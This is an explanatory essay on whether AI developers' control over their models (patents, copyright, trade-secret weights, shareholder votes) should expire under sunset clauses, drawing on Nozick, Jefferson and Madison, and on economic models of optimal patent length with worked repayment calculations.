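# Time limits and sunset clauses on privately earned control over AI

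## What developers control and which of their rights already expire

A time limit on private control over AI is a rule that ends a company's power over a system it has built, either after a set period or once some event has happened. A company that builds advanced AI may have earned some right to control it through the money it invested, the risk it took and the skill of its staff. Should that right eventually expire, as a patent does, and should it end once other people cannot do without the technology? A sunset clause is a term in a law, licence, contract or charter that ends a right unless someone acts to renew it. Whether AI needs one depends partly on what control companies have now and which parts of it the law already ends.

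The dispute over expiry is about control, which here means the power to decide how to build, use, price, share or withdraw an AI system. A company can have control without profits, or profits without control. Anthropic is a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable models of its time. In the first nine months of 2026 it took in $33.2 billion and made an operating loss of $1.26 billion, according to a securities filing that Lévesque (2026) cites in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, but it still decided who could use its models and on what terms. A government could tax away a developer's profits without reducing its control, or it could reduce that control by opening the developer's models to rivals for a royalty, while leaving it much of the income.

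### What a frontier developer holds

The most valuable thing a developer controls is usually the file containing its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The Leaflet's *The heart of AI is not the code, it is the weights* describes them as the largest single capital investment in building a model, and the source code as often unremarkable. A developer also has patents, code, unpublished training methods, data centres, user data and a channel to its customers. Shareholders have ultimate control over all of these through their votes for the company's directors.

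The table gives the legal term of each. The patent, trademark and secrecy rules come from TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's intellectual property treaty, and the American copyright terms come from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Duration of Copyright*.

| Holding | Main legal basis | When the right ends |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Patent law | 20 years from filing, as a minimum |
| Source code | Copyright | For US works made for hire, 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever is sooner |
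| Training methods | Trade secrecy | No term while the secret holds |
| Model weights | Trade secrecy and contract | No term while the secret holds |
| Computing power | Ownership or lease | No term for owned machines; leases end by contract |
| User data and distribution | Secrecy, contracts, trademarks | No general term; trademarks are renewable indefinitely |
| Shareholder votes | Company law and charter | No term unless the charter sets one |

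The votes are listed last, but whoever holds them directs everything listed above. Lévesque describes Alphabet as a traditional for-profit corporation, OpenAI as a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic as a public benefit corporation combined with a long-term benefit trust. A company of any of these kinds can outlast all its patents, and some founders hold shares with extra votes that last until the charter or the holder ends them.

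TRIPS also limits what a reforming government could do. Member states must grant patent terms of at least 20 years. They must also protect secret information "so long as" it stays secret, and a statute that ended protection after ten years would be hard to reconcile with that wording. But the treaty allows a shorter term for one computing technology, chip layouts. States must protect these for at least 10 years and may let protection lapse 15 years after the layout's creation. The treaty sets no comparable term for AI models.

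### The patent bargain

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited term, even if they later invent it independently. In exchange, the inventor must describe the invention in the application clearly and completely enough for a skilled person to carry it out. The description is already public when the term ends, and anyone may then use it. Economists judge the length of the term by weighing the need to compensate the inventor against the harm exclusivity does to everyone else.

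In *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court called this exchange the patent "bargain". Amgen, a drug company, had identified 26 antibodies that help to lower cholesterol and given the amino acid sequence of each. It then claimed every antibody that did the same job in the same way, which covered vastly more than those 26. The Court found the broad claims invalid because Amgen had not taught others how to make all the antibodies it claimed.

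AI developers face the same demand for disclosure. In the US chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), the law firm Sidley Austin contrasts two decisions of the patent office's appeal board. The board rejected claims from an applicant who had disclosed neither the algorithm nor how it generated its scores. It upheld claims from another who had described the type of model, its training inputs and outputs, and the training method. Applicants must disclose much of how their model works and is trained, but they do not have to deposit their training data.

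### Secrecy, a right without a term

Developers usually patent selected technical improvements and keep training data, weights and know-how confidential, according to Chambers. Trade secrecy requires no registration and covers things that patents and copyright may not, including bare numbers and knowledge of what failed. TRIPS requires that the information be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and be subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. None of these conditions is a time limit, so protection lasts as long as they are met, and the developer never has to publish the information.

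*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on what they disclose about their models. Training data was the most opaque area, as it had been in the 2023 and 2024 editions. Only two of 14 companies, IBM and Writer, disclosed how much computing their final training run used. This is good evidence that developers keep secrets, but weaker evidence of why. A developer may withhold details of its training data because it fears lawsuits from authors as much as it fears rivals, and Anthropic's settlement of about $1.5 billion over pirated books gives others reason to be careful.

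The US Supreme Court considered trade secrecy as an alternative to the patent in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974). Harshaw, a chemical company, had spent 17 years and more than $1 million learning to grow a 17-inch crystal for detecting radiation, and it kept several of its processes secret. Former employees joined a new firm, Bicron, which grew a crystal of the same size within about eight months of its founding. A trial court barred them from using 20 of the claimed secrets until the secrets became public or they obtained them lawfully. The Supreme Court had to decide whether a state could offer this protection, which had no fixed end date, alongside federal patents, which then lasted 17 years.

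The majority said yes. It called the chance that an inventor would rely on secrecy for a patentable invention "remote indeed", because secrecy gives weaker protection than a patent. It stops thieves and disloyal employees, but a rival may still discover the invention independently or work it out from the product. Justice Marshall agreed with the outcome but not with the majority's view of the incentive. He wrote that protection of "unlimited duration" is clearly better than a patent for an inventor who means to use an invention rather than license it. Justice Douglas dissented, objecting that Harshaw had obtained a perpetual injunction without disclosing anything in return.

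AI companies' handling of training methods fits Marshall's expectation better than the majority's. A frontier developer mostly runs its methods on its own machines and sells the results, which is the case he had in mind. But the majority's argument applies well to weights. It reasoned that where no patent is available, removing trade secret protection would produce no extra disclosure, since the owner never had a reason to apply for a patent.

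The majority also reasoned that if one person can discover something, others probably will before long, so a secret tends to lose its value even though the right to it has no end date. Nozick (1974) uses a similar idea in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* to argue for time limits on patents. Rediscovery costs more in AI than it did for crystals, because a rival who guesses the method still needs the computing power to try it.

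### Whether anyone owns the weights

Recent legal writing mostly concludes that weights fall outside both patent and copyright. Sidley Austin argues in Chambers that bare numerical values do not fit any category of thing that can be patented under American law, though a method of training, or a system that uses the weights, may still qualify. *Developing and protecting AI systems*, a guide from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, describes a similar distinction in Europe. The European Patent Office treats algorithms as abstract but grants patents on computer-implemented inventions that make a technical contribution.

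Whether copyright protects model weights is harder to settle. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) gives two reasons to doubt that it does. First, American copyright requires a human author who has exercised creative control. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the individual weights, much as a commissioned artist decides how to carry out a client's instructions. Second, weights are functional, and copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation.

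One argument for copyright in weights is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though humans can't read it either, and that a person who downloads weights copies the whole file. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. That seems right for a typical large model, but it is still a scholarly argument. Chambers reports that, as of mid-2026, no US decision had squarely established copyright in weights.

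Europe offers developers slightly more protection. Several scholars there also reject copyright in weights, but Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* proposes the EU's separate database right as a strong candidate. That right lasts 15 years, and a substantial new investment can start a fresh term. Chambers' EU chapter notes that the EU's AI Act adds duties for model providers but creates no new intellectual property rights. Since 1988, British law has protected computer-generated works that have no human author, which might have given developers another source of protection. Skadden's *Whose AI Is It Anyway?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the government proposed removing it.

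So the developer's legal rights to its most valuable asset, the model weights, are weak, but it can keep very tight control of them by restricting access. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving staff access to weights only when they need it and only for as long as they need it. It gives two purposes for such security, preventing misuse and protecting intellectual property. This makes expiry harder than it is for a drug patent, because the restrictions that keep out competitors also keep out criminals.

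Developers also exert control through terms of use, which commonly forbid customers to train competing models on a system's outputs. Henderson and Lemley contrast such terms with patents and copyrights, which expire and leave everyone free to use the material. They doubt that many of the terms would hold up in court, though developers can suspend accounts without going to court. They also found that no developer had yet sought damages or an injunction to enforce the terms.

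Other people may have rights in the file too. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), if a model contains a copy of a protected book in the legal sense, making the model infringes copyright, and so does each later download of its weights. Ending the developer's exclusivity would not affect the book author's claims.

### A model from 2026, seen from 2046

Suppose an American company trains a model in 2026, files two patent applications on its techniques that year, and lets customers reach the model only through its own servers. By the end of 2046 both patents will have expired, barring any extension, and anyone may use the two techniques. Copyright in the code will still have most of its term left. It will last until the end of 2121 if the company published the code in 2026, or until the end of 2146 if the code never left the company's servers.

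If the company has kept the weights and the unpublished parts of its training method secret, the law will still help it punish anyone who steals them. A European database right, if it applied at all, would have expired at the end of 2041, but no outsider would have seen the weights. The company may still own its data centres, though it will have replaced the machines. It will have been able to renew its trademark, and its shareholders will have the same votes as before.

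Present law would thus have ended one of the seven holdings in the table. Few people in 2046 would probably want a 20-year-old model anyway. The company's current model would be the valuable one, and it will have been built with the income, user data and know-how that the 2026 model brought in. It will also come with new patents and new secrets. A time limit on a single invention does not stop a company from using each model to build the next.

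### Expiry, regulation and seizure

A sunset is easy to confuse with other ways a government can reduce private control. Suppose a government wants hospitals to have secure access to the 2026 model from 2031 onwards. It could have set a sunset in advance, ending the developer's exclusivity in 2031. The developer would then lose the power to stop others from using the model but could keep using it. Nobody would have to show that the developer had done anything wrong, and the developer would have known the date when it invested.

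Regulation leaves the right with its holder but limits how the holder may use it. The government might cap the price the company charges hospitals, or forbid it to cut them off. TRIPS allows measures like these to protect public health, provided they are consistent with the rest of the treaty. It also lets a state authorise other people to use a patented invention without the owner's consent. The owner keeps the patent and receives "adequate remuneration", the permission is non-exclusive, and a court or other independent authority can review it. Forfeiture cancels the patent, again with an opportunity for judicial review.

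When a state seizes a model, it takes the weights, or the shares that carry control of them, and runs the model itself, so it now holds the power to exclude others. Expiry is supposed to leave no one with that power. Someone worried about concentrated control over AI might therefore welcome a sunset clause but fear nationalisation.

Once a patent expires, others can use the invention because its description is already public. Secret model weights stay on the developer's servers even after its exclusive legal rights end, so no one else can run them. A sunset clause on weights therefore also needs to require the developer to publish them or hand them over. This duty resembles the disclosure required of every patent applicant if the developer accepts it at the outset, but it is much closer to seizure if a government first introduces it in the final year.

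## Whether a fairly earned right can run out

A developer that knew the expiry date when it invested cannot complain that the government changed the rules. It may still ask why something it fairly earned should end at all, since people who buy a house do not lose it after 20 years. Three older arguments for expiry, originally made about patents, public debts and political office, would each support ending a different part of a developer's control.

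### What others would have found anyway

The American philosopher Robert Nozick is an unlikely supporter of time limits on patents, because he has to justify them within a theory that strongly favours owners. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he held that the only legitimate state is one that protects life, liberty, property and contract, and that it may not sacrifice one person's rights for the benefit of others.

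The Lockean proviso, which goes back to the 17th-century English philosopher John Locke, is the condition that taking something as property must not leave others worse off than if it had stayed free for use. Nozick reads the condition narrowly. A farmer who fences off a field breaks it if people who can no longer use the field end up worse off as a result, and even then she may keep the field if she compensates them. Leaving fewer fields to claim, or selling the same crop as a neighbour, does not alone break the condition.

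Nozick then imagines someone who finds a new substance in a remote place, discovers that it cures a disease and takes the whole supply. At first this harms nobody, because nobody else would have found it. As the years pass it becomes more likely that someone would have, and he suggests that the finder's right might shrink accordingly, perhaps through a limit on leaving the substance to heirs. He applies the same reasoning to inventions:

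1. An inventor who excludes others deprives them of nothing, so long as they would not have had the invention without her.
2. Sooner or later, someone else would have invented it.
3. From then on, her right to exclude leaves others worse off than if she had never invented it.
4. A property right may not leave others worse off in this way.
5. Her right to exclude should therefore last about as long as independent discovery would have taken.

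Nozick thinks anyone who independently makes the same invention should be free to use and sell it at once, though they may have to prove that they did not copy it. He adds the time limit on patents because such proof is rarely possible. People who know of an invention seldom try to reinvent it, so a legislator has to estimate how long they would have needed if they had not known of it, and Nozick calls the limit "a rough rule of thumb".

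In *A Point So Fundamental*, a study of Nozick's remarks on intellectual property, Lehto (2026) finds this solution "somewhat ad hoc". The inventor loses a right because of a guess about hypothetical people. Once the patent lapses, anyone can use the invention, so researchers who would have made the discovery themselves gain no more than people who never could have. Lehto also questions why a title to land should last forever if a patent should not, since latecomers would have reached most land eventually.

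Nozick has a good answer to an inventor who objects to losing her patent. In his theory the proviso is part of every title from the start, so she loses nothing she ever owned when the patent lapses on time. The case of the would-be inventors is harder for him. If one of them had succeeded, the public would have had a second seller and probably a lower price, but not free use. Letting everyone use the invention once the patent lapses therefore gives the public somewhat more than Nozick's premises support.

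Some philosophers would accept time limits on land ownership too. *The Lockean Proviso* (1982) cites the legal theorist Honoré, who doubted that property rights of indefinite length are the easiest to justify when resources are finite. A defender of permanent land titles needs to explain why land differs from AI, but it is possible to support time limits on AI without defending permanent titles to anything.

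### How long rediscovery takes in AI

Nobody can observe how long the rest of the world would have needed to build today's best models without the companies that built them. The nearest measure is how far open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, lag behind closed models, which customers reach through the developer's servers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and looks back to the first day that a publicly available closed model reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

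The lag at release is more useful for Nozick's purpose. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score, so by this measure the follower needed about two months. The other 29 of the 93 days passed after the release. Raschka gives launch lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo.

The lag also depends on the skill. The research group Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months in general capability since January 2026. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at six to seven months in October.

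The measured lag also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by roughly four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers cannot train on questions they have not seen.

A legislator who wanted to base a statutory term on these numbers would also find them unstable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks the lag over time and finds that it ranged from 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, to 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3. A term based on the longer lag would be more than four times as long as one based on the shorter. But all these figures are far below the 20 years of a patent.

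### Followers who learn from the leader

Nozick warned that once people know of an invention, the notion of independent discovery becomes "murky at best". AI developers have made it murkier through distillation, in which they train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It says that distillation can give competitors powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time that independent development would take. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September.

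If the accusations are right, the company with the shortest current lag did not rediscover everything for itself. It is unclear how much it relied on distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the American agencies' disclosures nor Anthropic's measure the practice's role in China's AI sector as a whole. Outsiders can rarely check a particular model either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. American developers also borrow from Chinese ones and now build products on their open models, according to Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026).

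Distillation makes the observed lag shorter than the time true rediscovery would take. Unreleased models do too, because, as Raschka points out, a company may have reached a score privately well before the public could see it. Still, these errors would have to be very large to justify a long term. If they hid three-quarters of the time Moonshot would have needed on its own, the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro would be 256 days instead of 64, which is still less than nine months.

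Competition among the closed developers suggests an even shorter term. Mantell and Stewart report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October 2026. If one of these companies had never existed, the other would probably have reached the same level at about the same time. Nozick asks only when someone else would have made the invention, so a rival counts even if it keeps its model closed. On that reading, a developer would have almost no exclusive right to a general level of ability, though others might take much longer to discover a particular training technique.

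So the rule gives a short term, but what would end is less clear. Nozick describes a medical researcher who makes a new drug from ordinary chemicals and refuses to sell it except on her own terms. He sees nothing wrong with this, because others can still buy the same chemicals. Lehto adds that the researcher needs no patent to refuse, and that owners have no duty to share what they know about their inventions.

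A developer that keeps its weights secret is in much the same position. Its rivals remain free to train their own models. Nozick's rule would cut the term of the developer's patents from 20 years to months, but it would let the developer keep its most valuable asset, the weights, secret. A government that wanted to force their release would need a different argument.

One weakness of the comparison with the researcher is that advanced chips are much harder to obtain than ordinary chemicals. Nozick holds that a person who may not take the whole supply of something also may not take part of it and buy the rest. A developer that acquired so much computing power that nobody else could train a comparable model would lose the researcher's defence. Nozick thought a buyer would almost never acquire a whole supply this way, because the price of what remains rises as the buyer acquires more.

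### The claims of the next generation

Thomas Jefferson argued for a time limit on different grounds. In September 1789, while in France at the start of its revolution, he wrote to James Madison, then a member of the first US Congress. The letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, starts from a principle that Jefferson takes to be self-evident: the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living. A usufruct is a right to use something and enjoy what it produces without owning it.

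On this view, a person's share goes back to society when she dies. Her heirs may receive it, but only because society's laws give it to them. Jefferson then extends the argument to generations. If no individual can burden the land after her death, no generation can either, since its rights are only the sum of its members' rights. Each generation is related to the next as one independent nation is to another. If the French under Louis XV had borrowed from Genoa and spent the money on food and drink, the French of 1789 would have owed the lenders nothing.

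Jefferson calculated how long a generation's decisions could bind. He first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could take on a debt for 34 years, but at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he then asked how long it takes for half of the people over 21 on a given date to die. He assumed a constant number of births each year and took the pattern of deaths from a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died. He calculated that half of these adults would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every debt, law and constitution naturally expires after that time. The same method would give a longer term today because people live longer.

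Jefferson expected Madison to object that a living majority can always repeal an old law. He replied that repeal is much harder than it sounds, because the people cannot all assemble, they are unequally represented, factions capture public councils, and bribery corrupts those councils. A law that expires automatically avoids these obstacles. A government that grants a company control over AI and plans to reconsider if things go badly would face them when it tried to revoke the grant.

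Jefferson extended the principle to hereditary offices and to "perpetual monopolies in commerce, the arts and sciences". A legislature could grant these for its own time, he argued, but no longer. Even a holder who had paid for a privilege had bought something the seller had no right to sell, so compensation would be a matter of generosity. The principle rules out permanent rights but does not favour short ones, and Jefferson himself proposed lengthening protection for new inventions and copyrights from 14 years to 19.

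### Madison's reply

Madison answered in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* in February 1790 that if the earth is nature's gift to the living, the gift covers only the earth in its natural state. The dead have improved it, and people who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. Some debts also benefit people not yet born, such as those taken on to repel an invasion. Madison cared that later generations should not owe more than they had received.

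This objection is stronger for AI than it was for land. A field exists whether or not anyone farms it, but a model exists only because a company trained it, so it is nearly all improvement. However, developers train models on text and images that other people made. *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* sets Madison's point beside a related one, that a landowner owns only the value of her improvements and owes the community a ground-rent for the land itself. Applied to AI, the ground-rent argument would support a payment from developers to the public but would not, by itself, support ending their control.

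Madison also had practical objections. If all laws lapsed every 19 years, most property rights would lapse too, and people would fight over whether to restore those rights. Property would lose value as the date approached, and people would have less reason to work steadily. He agreed with Jefferson that repeal is difficult and that a chance to reject a law protects people better against oppression than the power to repeal it. But the obstacles that block repeal would also block renewal, so a country might lose laws it wanted to keep. This is a strong objection to ending all laws at once, but a much weaker one to a sunset on one kind of right, which leaves the rest of the law in place. Madison allowed that the principle might be useful in particular cases.

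He proposed tacit assent instead, arguing that when people do not object to an established law, one may infer that they accept it. Without some such assumption, nobody born into a society would be bound by its laws until they had expressly agreed to them. The inference is reasonable as long as people who object can do something about the law. It fails under lock-in, where ordinary means can no longer remove or limit whoever holds power, because silence may then mean only that objecting is useless.

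Jefferson's argument gives little reason to limit a developer's power over the people it deals with now, because they belong to the same generation as the developer. A 19-year right granted in December 2026 would last until December 2045, by which time hardly anyone would want the model. The argument is more useful against control that never ends. In Jefferson's scheme, a person's holdings return to society when she dies, but a company can last indefinitely. He had such institutions in mind when he listed lands given in perpetuity to the church, hospitals and orders of chivalry. The closest match among a developer's holdings is a founder's extra votes, if the charter lets them last forever or pass to heirs.

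### Whether control is more like an office

A mayor may have worked for 30 years to win the post and may be the best person for it. The city will still hold another election when her term ends. She cannot sell the post or leave it to her daughter, but she may keep the salary she earned. Someone could accept that a developer fairly earned its position and still think that its control should work in the same way:

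1. A person who makes decisions that others must live with, and cannot easily escape, has power over them.
2. Skill and effort may be good reasons to give someone such power, but they do not make it her property.
3. The people under the power must have some way to end it without the holder's consent.
4. A developer can have this kind of power, because it decides what its system will do, who may use it and when to withdraw it.
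5. When it does, its control should end after a term unless those people agree to extend it.

The argument separates control from profit, as the mayor's case does. Shareholders could keep their dividends while losing the right to choose the directors. The size of the original investment is also largely irrelevant to how long control should last. A company that spent twice as much on a model might be entitled to twice the return, but not to decide for other people for twice as long.

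Jefferson's reasoning about hereditary offices also applies to a developer's control over AI, even though the public creates an office for a public purpose and nobody appointed the developer. The offices on his list had been family possessions, and some holders or their ancestors had bought them. He still thought a later legislature could abolish them, because an earlier one could grant them only for its own time. A developer's control also rests partly on law, including the rules that protect trade secrets and shareholders' votes.

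A more serious problem for the argument is that some offices have no terms. American federal judges serve for life, subject to impeachment, which many people think makes them more independent. The third premise requires only some way to remove the holder, and a regulator or a court could in principle provide it. The advantage of a fixed term is that nobody has to prove misconduct, which is hard when the company knows far more about its systems than outsiders do. So the argument makes a strong case for accountability, but a weaker one for a fixed term as the best way to achieve it.

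When a mayor's term ends, the office also passes to a successor, whereas a patent's power to exclude ends when the patent expires. A developer's control might pass to a new board in the same way as the mayor's office, and the board would keep the weights just as secret. That would suit people who fear both a permanent private ruler and the release of a dangerous model, as long as they trust whoever chooses the board.

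### When a customer relation becomes rule

Libertarians would reject the fourth premise. A government can fine or imprison people who disobey it, whereas a company can only refuse to deal with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the natural rights in Nozick's theory as negative, meaning that they protect people from interference and do not oblige anyone to serve them. A customer who dislikes a developer's terms can go elsewhere or do without, and is then no worse off than if the developer had never existed.

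Nozick draws the same line in his account of how a state could arise. He imagines private agencies that protect their clients. One of them becomes a monopoly because it uses force in its conflicts with the others. He says "a similar tale cannot be told about other businesses", which only compete.

This reply is convincing for most customers today. A company that falls out with Anthropic can buy from OpenAI or Google, or run Kimi on its own machines and accept a lag of about three months. A hospital defending itself against hackers may find it harder to switch to an open model. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best open model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, performs at the level closed models reached six to seven months earlier, and the hospital's attackers may be using something newer.

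The reply weakens as these alternatives disappear. Even Nozick denies that the owner of the last water hole in a desert may charge whatever he likes. The reply also does not cover people who were never customers. If an employer uses a model to screen job applicants, the applicants have no contract with the developer and may not even know which model rejected them. They could complain to the employer, but if most employers used the same model, they would face the same judgment at most other places they applied.

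The reply fails altogether once a company's systems help the state use force. If a police force or an army depends on a model that its developer can alter or switch off, the developer can influence whom the state arrests or attacks. Nozick exempted ordinary businesses from his account of the state because they do not use force, so the exemption would no longer cover this developer. A contract with the government would not restore it, because the people facing arrest did not sign the contract.

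A longer lag between closed and open models gives the developer a longer term under the argument from rediscovery, but it strengthens the argument that the developer's control is an office. If the lag is three months, Nozick's rule gives the developer a very short term, but customers also have alternatives, so the developer looks less like a ruler. If the lag grew to ten years, the rule would let the developer exclude others for a decade, when its customers would have the fewest alternatives and the case for treating its control as an office would be strongest.

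## How long exclusive control must last to repay the investment

The rediscovery rule would end a developer's exclusive rights within months, even if the developer had not yet earned back what it spent. If rivals could copy every new model that soon, companies might stop building them. Economists therefore ask how long exclusivity must last to make an invention worth paying for, and how much harm it does in the meantime.

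### Nordhaus's model of patent length

Information is expensive to produce but cheap to reproduce, as the American economist Nordhaus (1967) pointed out in *The Optimal Life of a Patent*. In a free market, companies may respond by not producing it at all or by keeping it to themselves. In a 1969 book he worked out how long a patent should last. Budish, Roin and Williams (2016), in *Patents and Research Investments*, restate his model in a simpler form:

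1. A legislature sets the number of years for which an inventor can keep competitors out. After that anyone may enter the market, and the inventor's profit falls to zero.
2. A company looks at a project's cost, its chance of success, the yearly profit it would bring and the years before it becomes obsolete. It goes ahead if the expected profit from its years of monopoly at least covers the cost.
3. Adding a year to the term makes some further projects worth pursuing. Society gains the value of those inventions, minus their cost.
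4. The extra year also applies to inventions that companies would have made anyway. Their users pay a monopoly price for a year longer, and some people go without.
5. The best term is the one at which the gain from another year equals the loss.

The loss in the fourth step comes from the customers whom the high price drives away. What the remaining customers overpay is not a loss to society, because the seller gains it. If a clinic would pay $8 for an AI service that costs $3 to supply, but the developer charges $10, the clinic goes without and society loses $5, which economists call deadweight loss. A developer can reduce this loss by selling a cheaper version to customers who cannot afford the full price.

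Suppose 100 inventions are still useful when a ten-year term ends, and another year of monopoly would cause a deadweight loss of $2 million on each. The extra year would cost society $200 million. If it would also lead to three new inventions with a net value of $100 million each, the gain would be $300 million, and the legislature should grant the extra year. If a twelfth year would lead to only one more invention, the legislature should stop at eleven.

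The best term therefore differs between technologies. Budish and colleagues suggest, for example, that drugs should have a longer term than software if, without patents, companies would be much more likely to develop new software than new drugs. Frontier AI is hard to place between the two because it is software, but its developers, like drug companies, have to spend a great deal before they know whether the product will sell.

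### The missing number

To use the model, a legislature needs to know how much more research companies would do if the term were a year longer. Budish and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on this. They review studies of Japan's 1988 patent reforms, of drug patent laws in 26 countries, and of major changes in 60 countries over 150 years. None found a measurable rise in research by domestic companies. However, a company that sells worldwide has little reason to do more research when one small country lengthens its term.

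Budish and colleagues also review a study of the TRIPS treaty, which changed patent terms. An increase of 114 days was associated with a 21 per cent rise in patent applications, which would imply 66 per cent for a full year. But many applicants timed their filings around the change, so the rise may reflect when they applied rather than how much they invented. From their own work on cancer drugs, Budish and colleagues calculate that an extra year of patent term might raise research investment by 7 to 24 per cent. They offer this only as an illustration, because it assumes that shorter clinical trials encourage research solely by leaving more of the patent term to use.

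The model also fixes the date of the invention in advance. *A Minimum Optimal Patent Term* drops that assumption and finds that, up to a point, a longer term can make the right expire sooner. Suppose that with a five-year term, companies would wait until 2040, when the invention has become cheaper to develop, and the right would end in 2045. A ten-year term might persuade one of them to invest in 2030. The public would then get the invention ten years sooner and free use of it five years sooner, in 2040. The paper counts this as a clear gain in welfare, but people who think AI is already advancing too fast for anyone to make it safe would disagree.

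### Length and breadth

A right also has breadth, which is how different a rival's product must be to avoid infringing it. A patent on a training method could cover one exact procedure or every procedure that gives a similar result. A narrower patent usually earns less each year, so it must last longer to give the inventor the same reward.

Gilbert and Shapiro (1990), in *Optimal Patent Length and Breadth*, set out conditions under which the best patent never expires and is only broad enough to provide the reward the inventor needs. If each increase in breadth does more harm for the same additional profit, letting the inventor earn a little every year forever does less harm than letting them earn a lot for a short time. But a narrow patent can also drive customers to worse substitutes, and where that loss is large, a short, broad patent may be better.

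The answer changes again when inventions build on each other. Riis and Shi (2012) find in *Sequential Innovation and Optimal Patent Design* that, for a given reward, patents that create more value for society should be shorter but broader.

A right to stop people copying a particular file of model weights is narrow, since rivals may still train their own models, whereas a right to stop anyone else from building a system of similar ability would be extremely broad. On Gilbert and Shapiro's reasoning, a narrow right might do little harm even if it were perpetual. But if nobody else could get enough computing power to train a comparable model, the narrow right would in practice keep out all competitors, and the economic case for letting it last forever would weaken.

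### Repaying a $100 billion investment

Investors value money they receive in 20 years less than money they receive now. If a right brings in a profit of P a year for T years, and investors discount future income at a yearly rate r, the right is worth this much today:

P(1 − e^(−rT)) / r

A right that never ends is worth P/r, and a right that lasts T years is worth a share 1 − e^(−rT) of that, where e is about 2.718. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a 20-year right is worth 63 per cent as much as a perpetual one. At 10 per cent, it is worth 86 per cent as much. The higher the return investors demand, the less they lose when a right expires after 20 years.

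Suppose a developer spends $100 billion on a model and then earns $20 billion a year from it, after running costs. If its investors require a return of 10 per cent a year, a perpetual right would be worth $200 billion. The developer needs half of that value to break even, which takes about 6.9 years. Without discounting it would take five years, and the other 1.9 years of earnings compensate the investors for waiting.

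The project might also fail and earn nothing. If its chance of success is 60 per cent, success must be worth about $167 billion, because 60 per cent of that equals the $100 billion outlay. The developer then needs a term of about 17.9 years. If the chance is only 25 per cent, success must be worth $400 billion. Even a perpetual right would bring only half that, so no term would be long enough.

Developers can therefore cite the risk they took as a reason for a longer term, but only up to a point. A government that wanted the project with a 25 per cent chance of success to go ahead would have to subsidise it or raise its yearly profit in some other way. It should also check that the developer has not counted the risk twice, once in the chance of success and again in a higher return to cover possible failure.

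Arditti (1966), in *A Word on Optimal Patent Life*, proposed giving each project just enough time to make it worth starting. This would avoid the waste of a uniform term, but the government would need to know each developer's chance of success. In this example, a developer with a 90 per cent chance would need only 8.1 years, but it would gain almost ten more if it persuaded the government that its chance had been 60 per cent.

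The calculation also assumes that profits stop on the day the right expires. Scherer (2014), in *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection*, criticises Nordhaus's theory for virtually ignoring the advantages of being first. Gallini and Scotchmer (2001), in *Intellectual Property*, add that an innovator can be protected without any formal right by secrecy, encryption and network effects (where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it). If the developer kept a quarter of its profit after expiry, it would need only 4.1 years of exclusivity with certain success, and 15.0 years with a 60 per cent chance of success.

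### Growing profits and ageing models

AI profits are unlikely to stay constant. The table shows how many years of exclusivity the same $100 billion project needs if its profit starts at $20 billion a year and then grows or shrinks steadily.

| Yearly change in profit | Success certain | 60% chance | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 5% | 9.2 | No term suffices | No term suffices |
| Constant | 6.9 | 17.9 | No term suffices |
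| Grows by 10% | 5.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |
| Grows by 30% | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.0 |

When profits grow at 10 per cent, growth exactly offsets the discount rate, so one can add up the yearly $20 billion without discounting. Budish and colleagues make the same assumption to simplify their version of the model. Faster growth shortens the term needed and can make very risky projects worthwhile. A developer that expects its market to grow quickly therefore has a weaker case for a long right than one whose market is flat.

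Obsolescence makes the investment harder to repay. If the model became worthless after two years, the developer would collect only about $36 billion in today's money. A 20-year right would not help, because customers would already have left. To break even in two years, the developer would need to earn about $55 billion a year.

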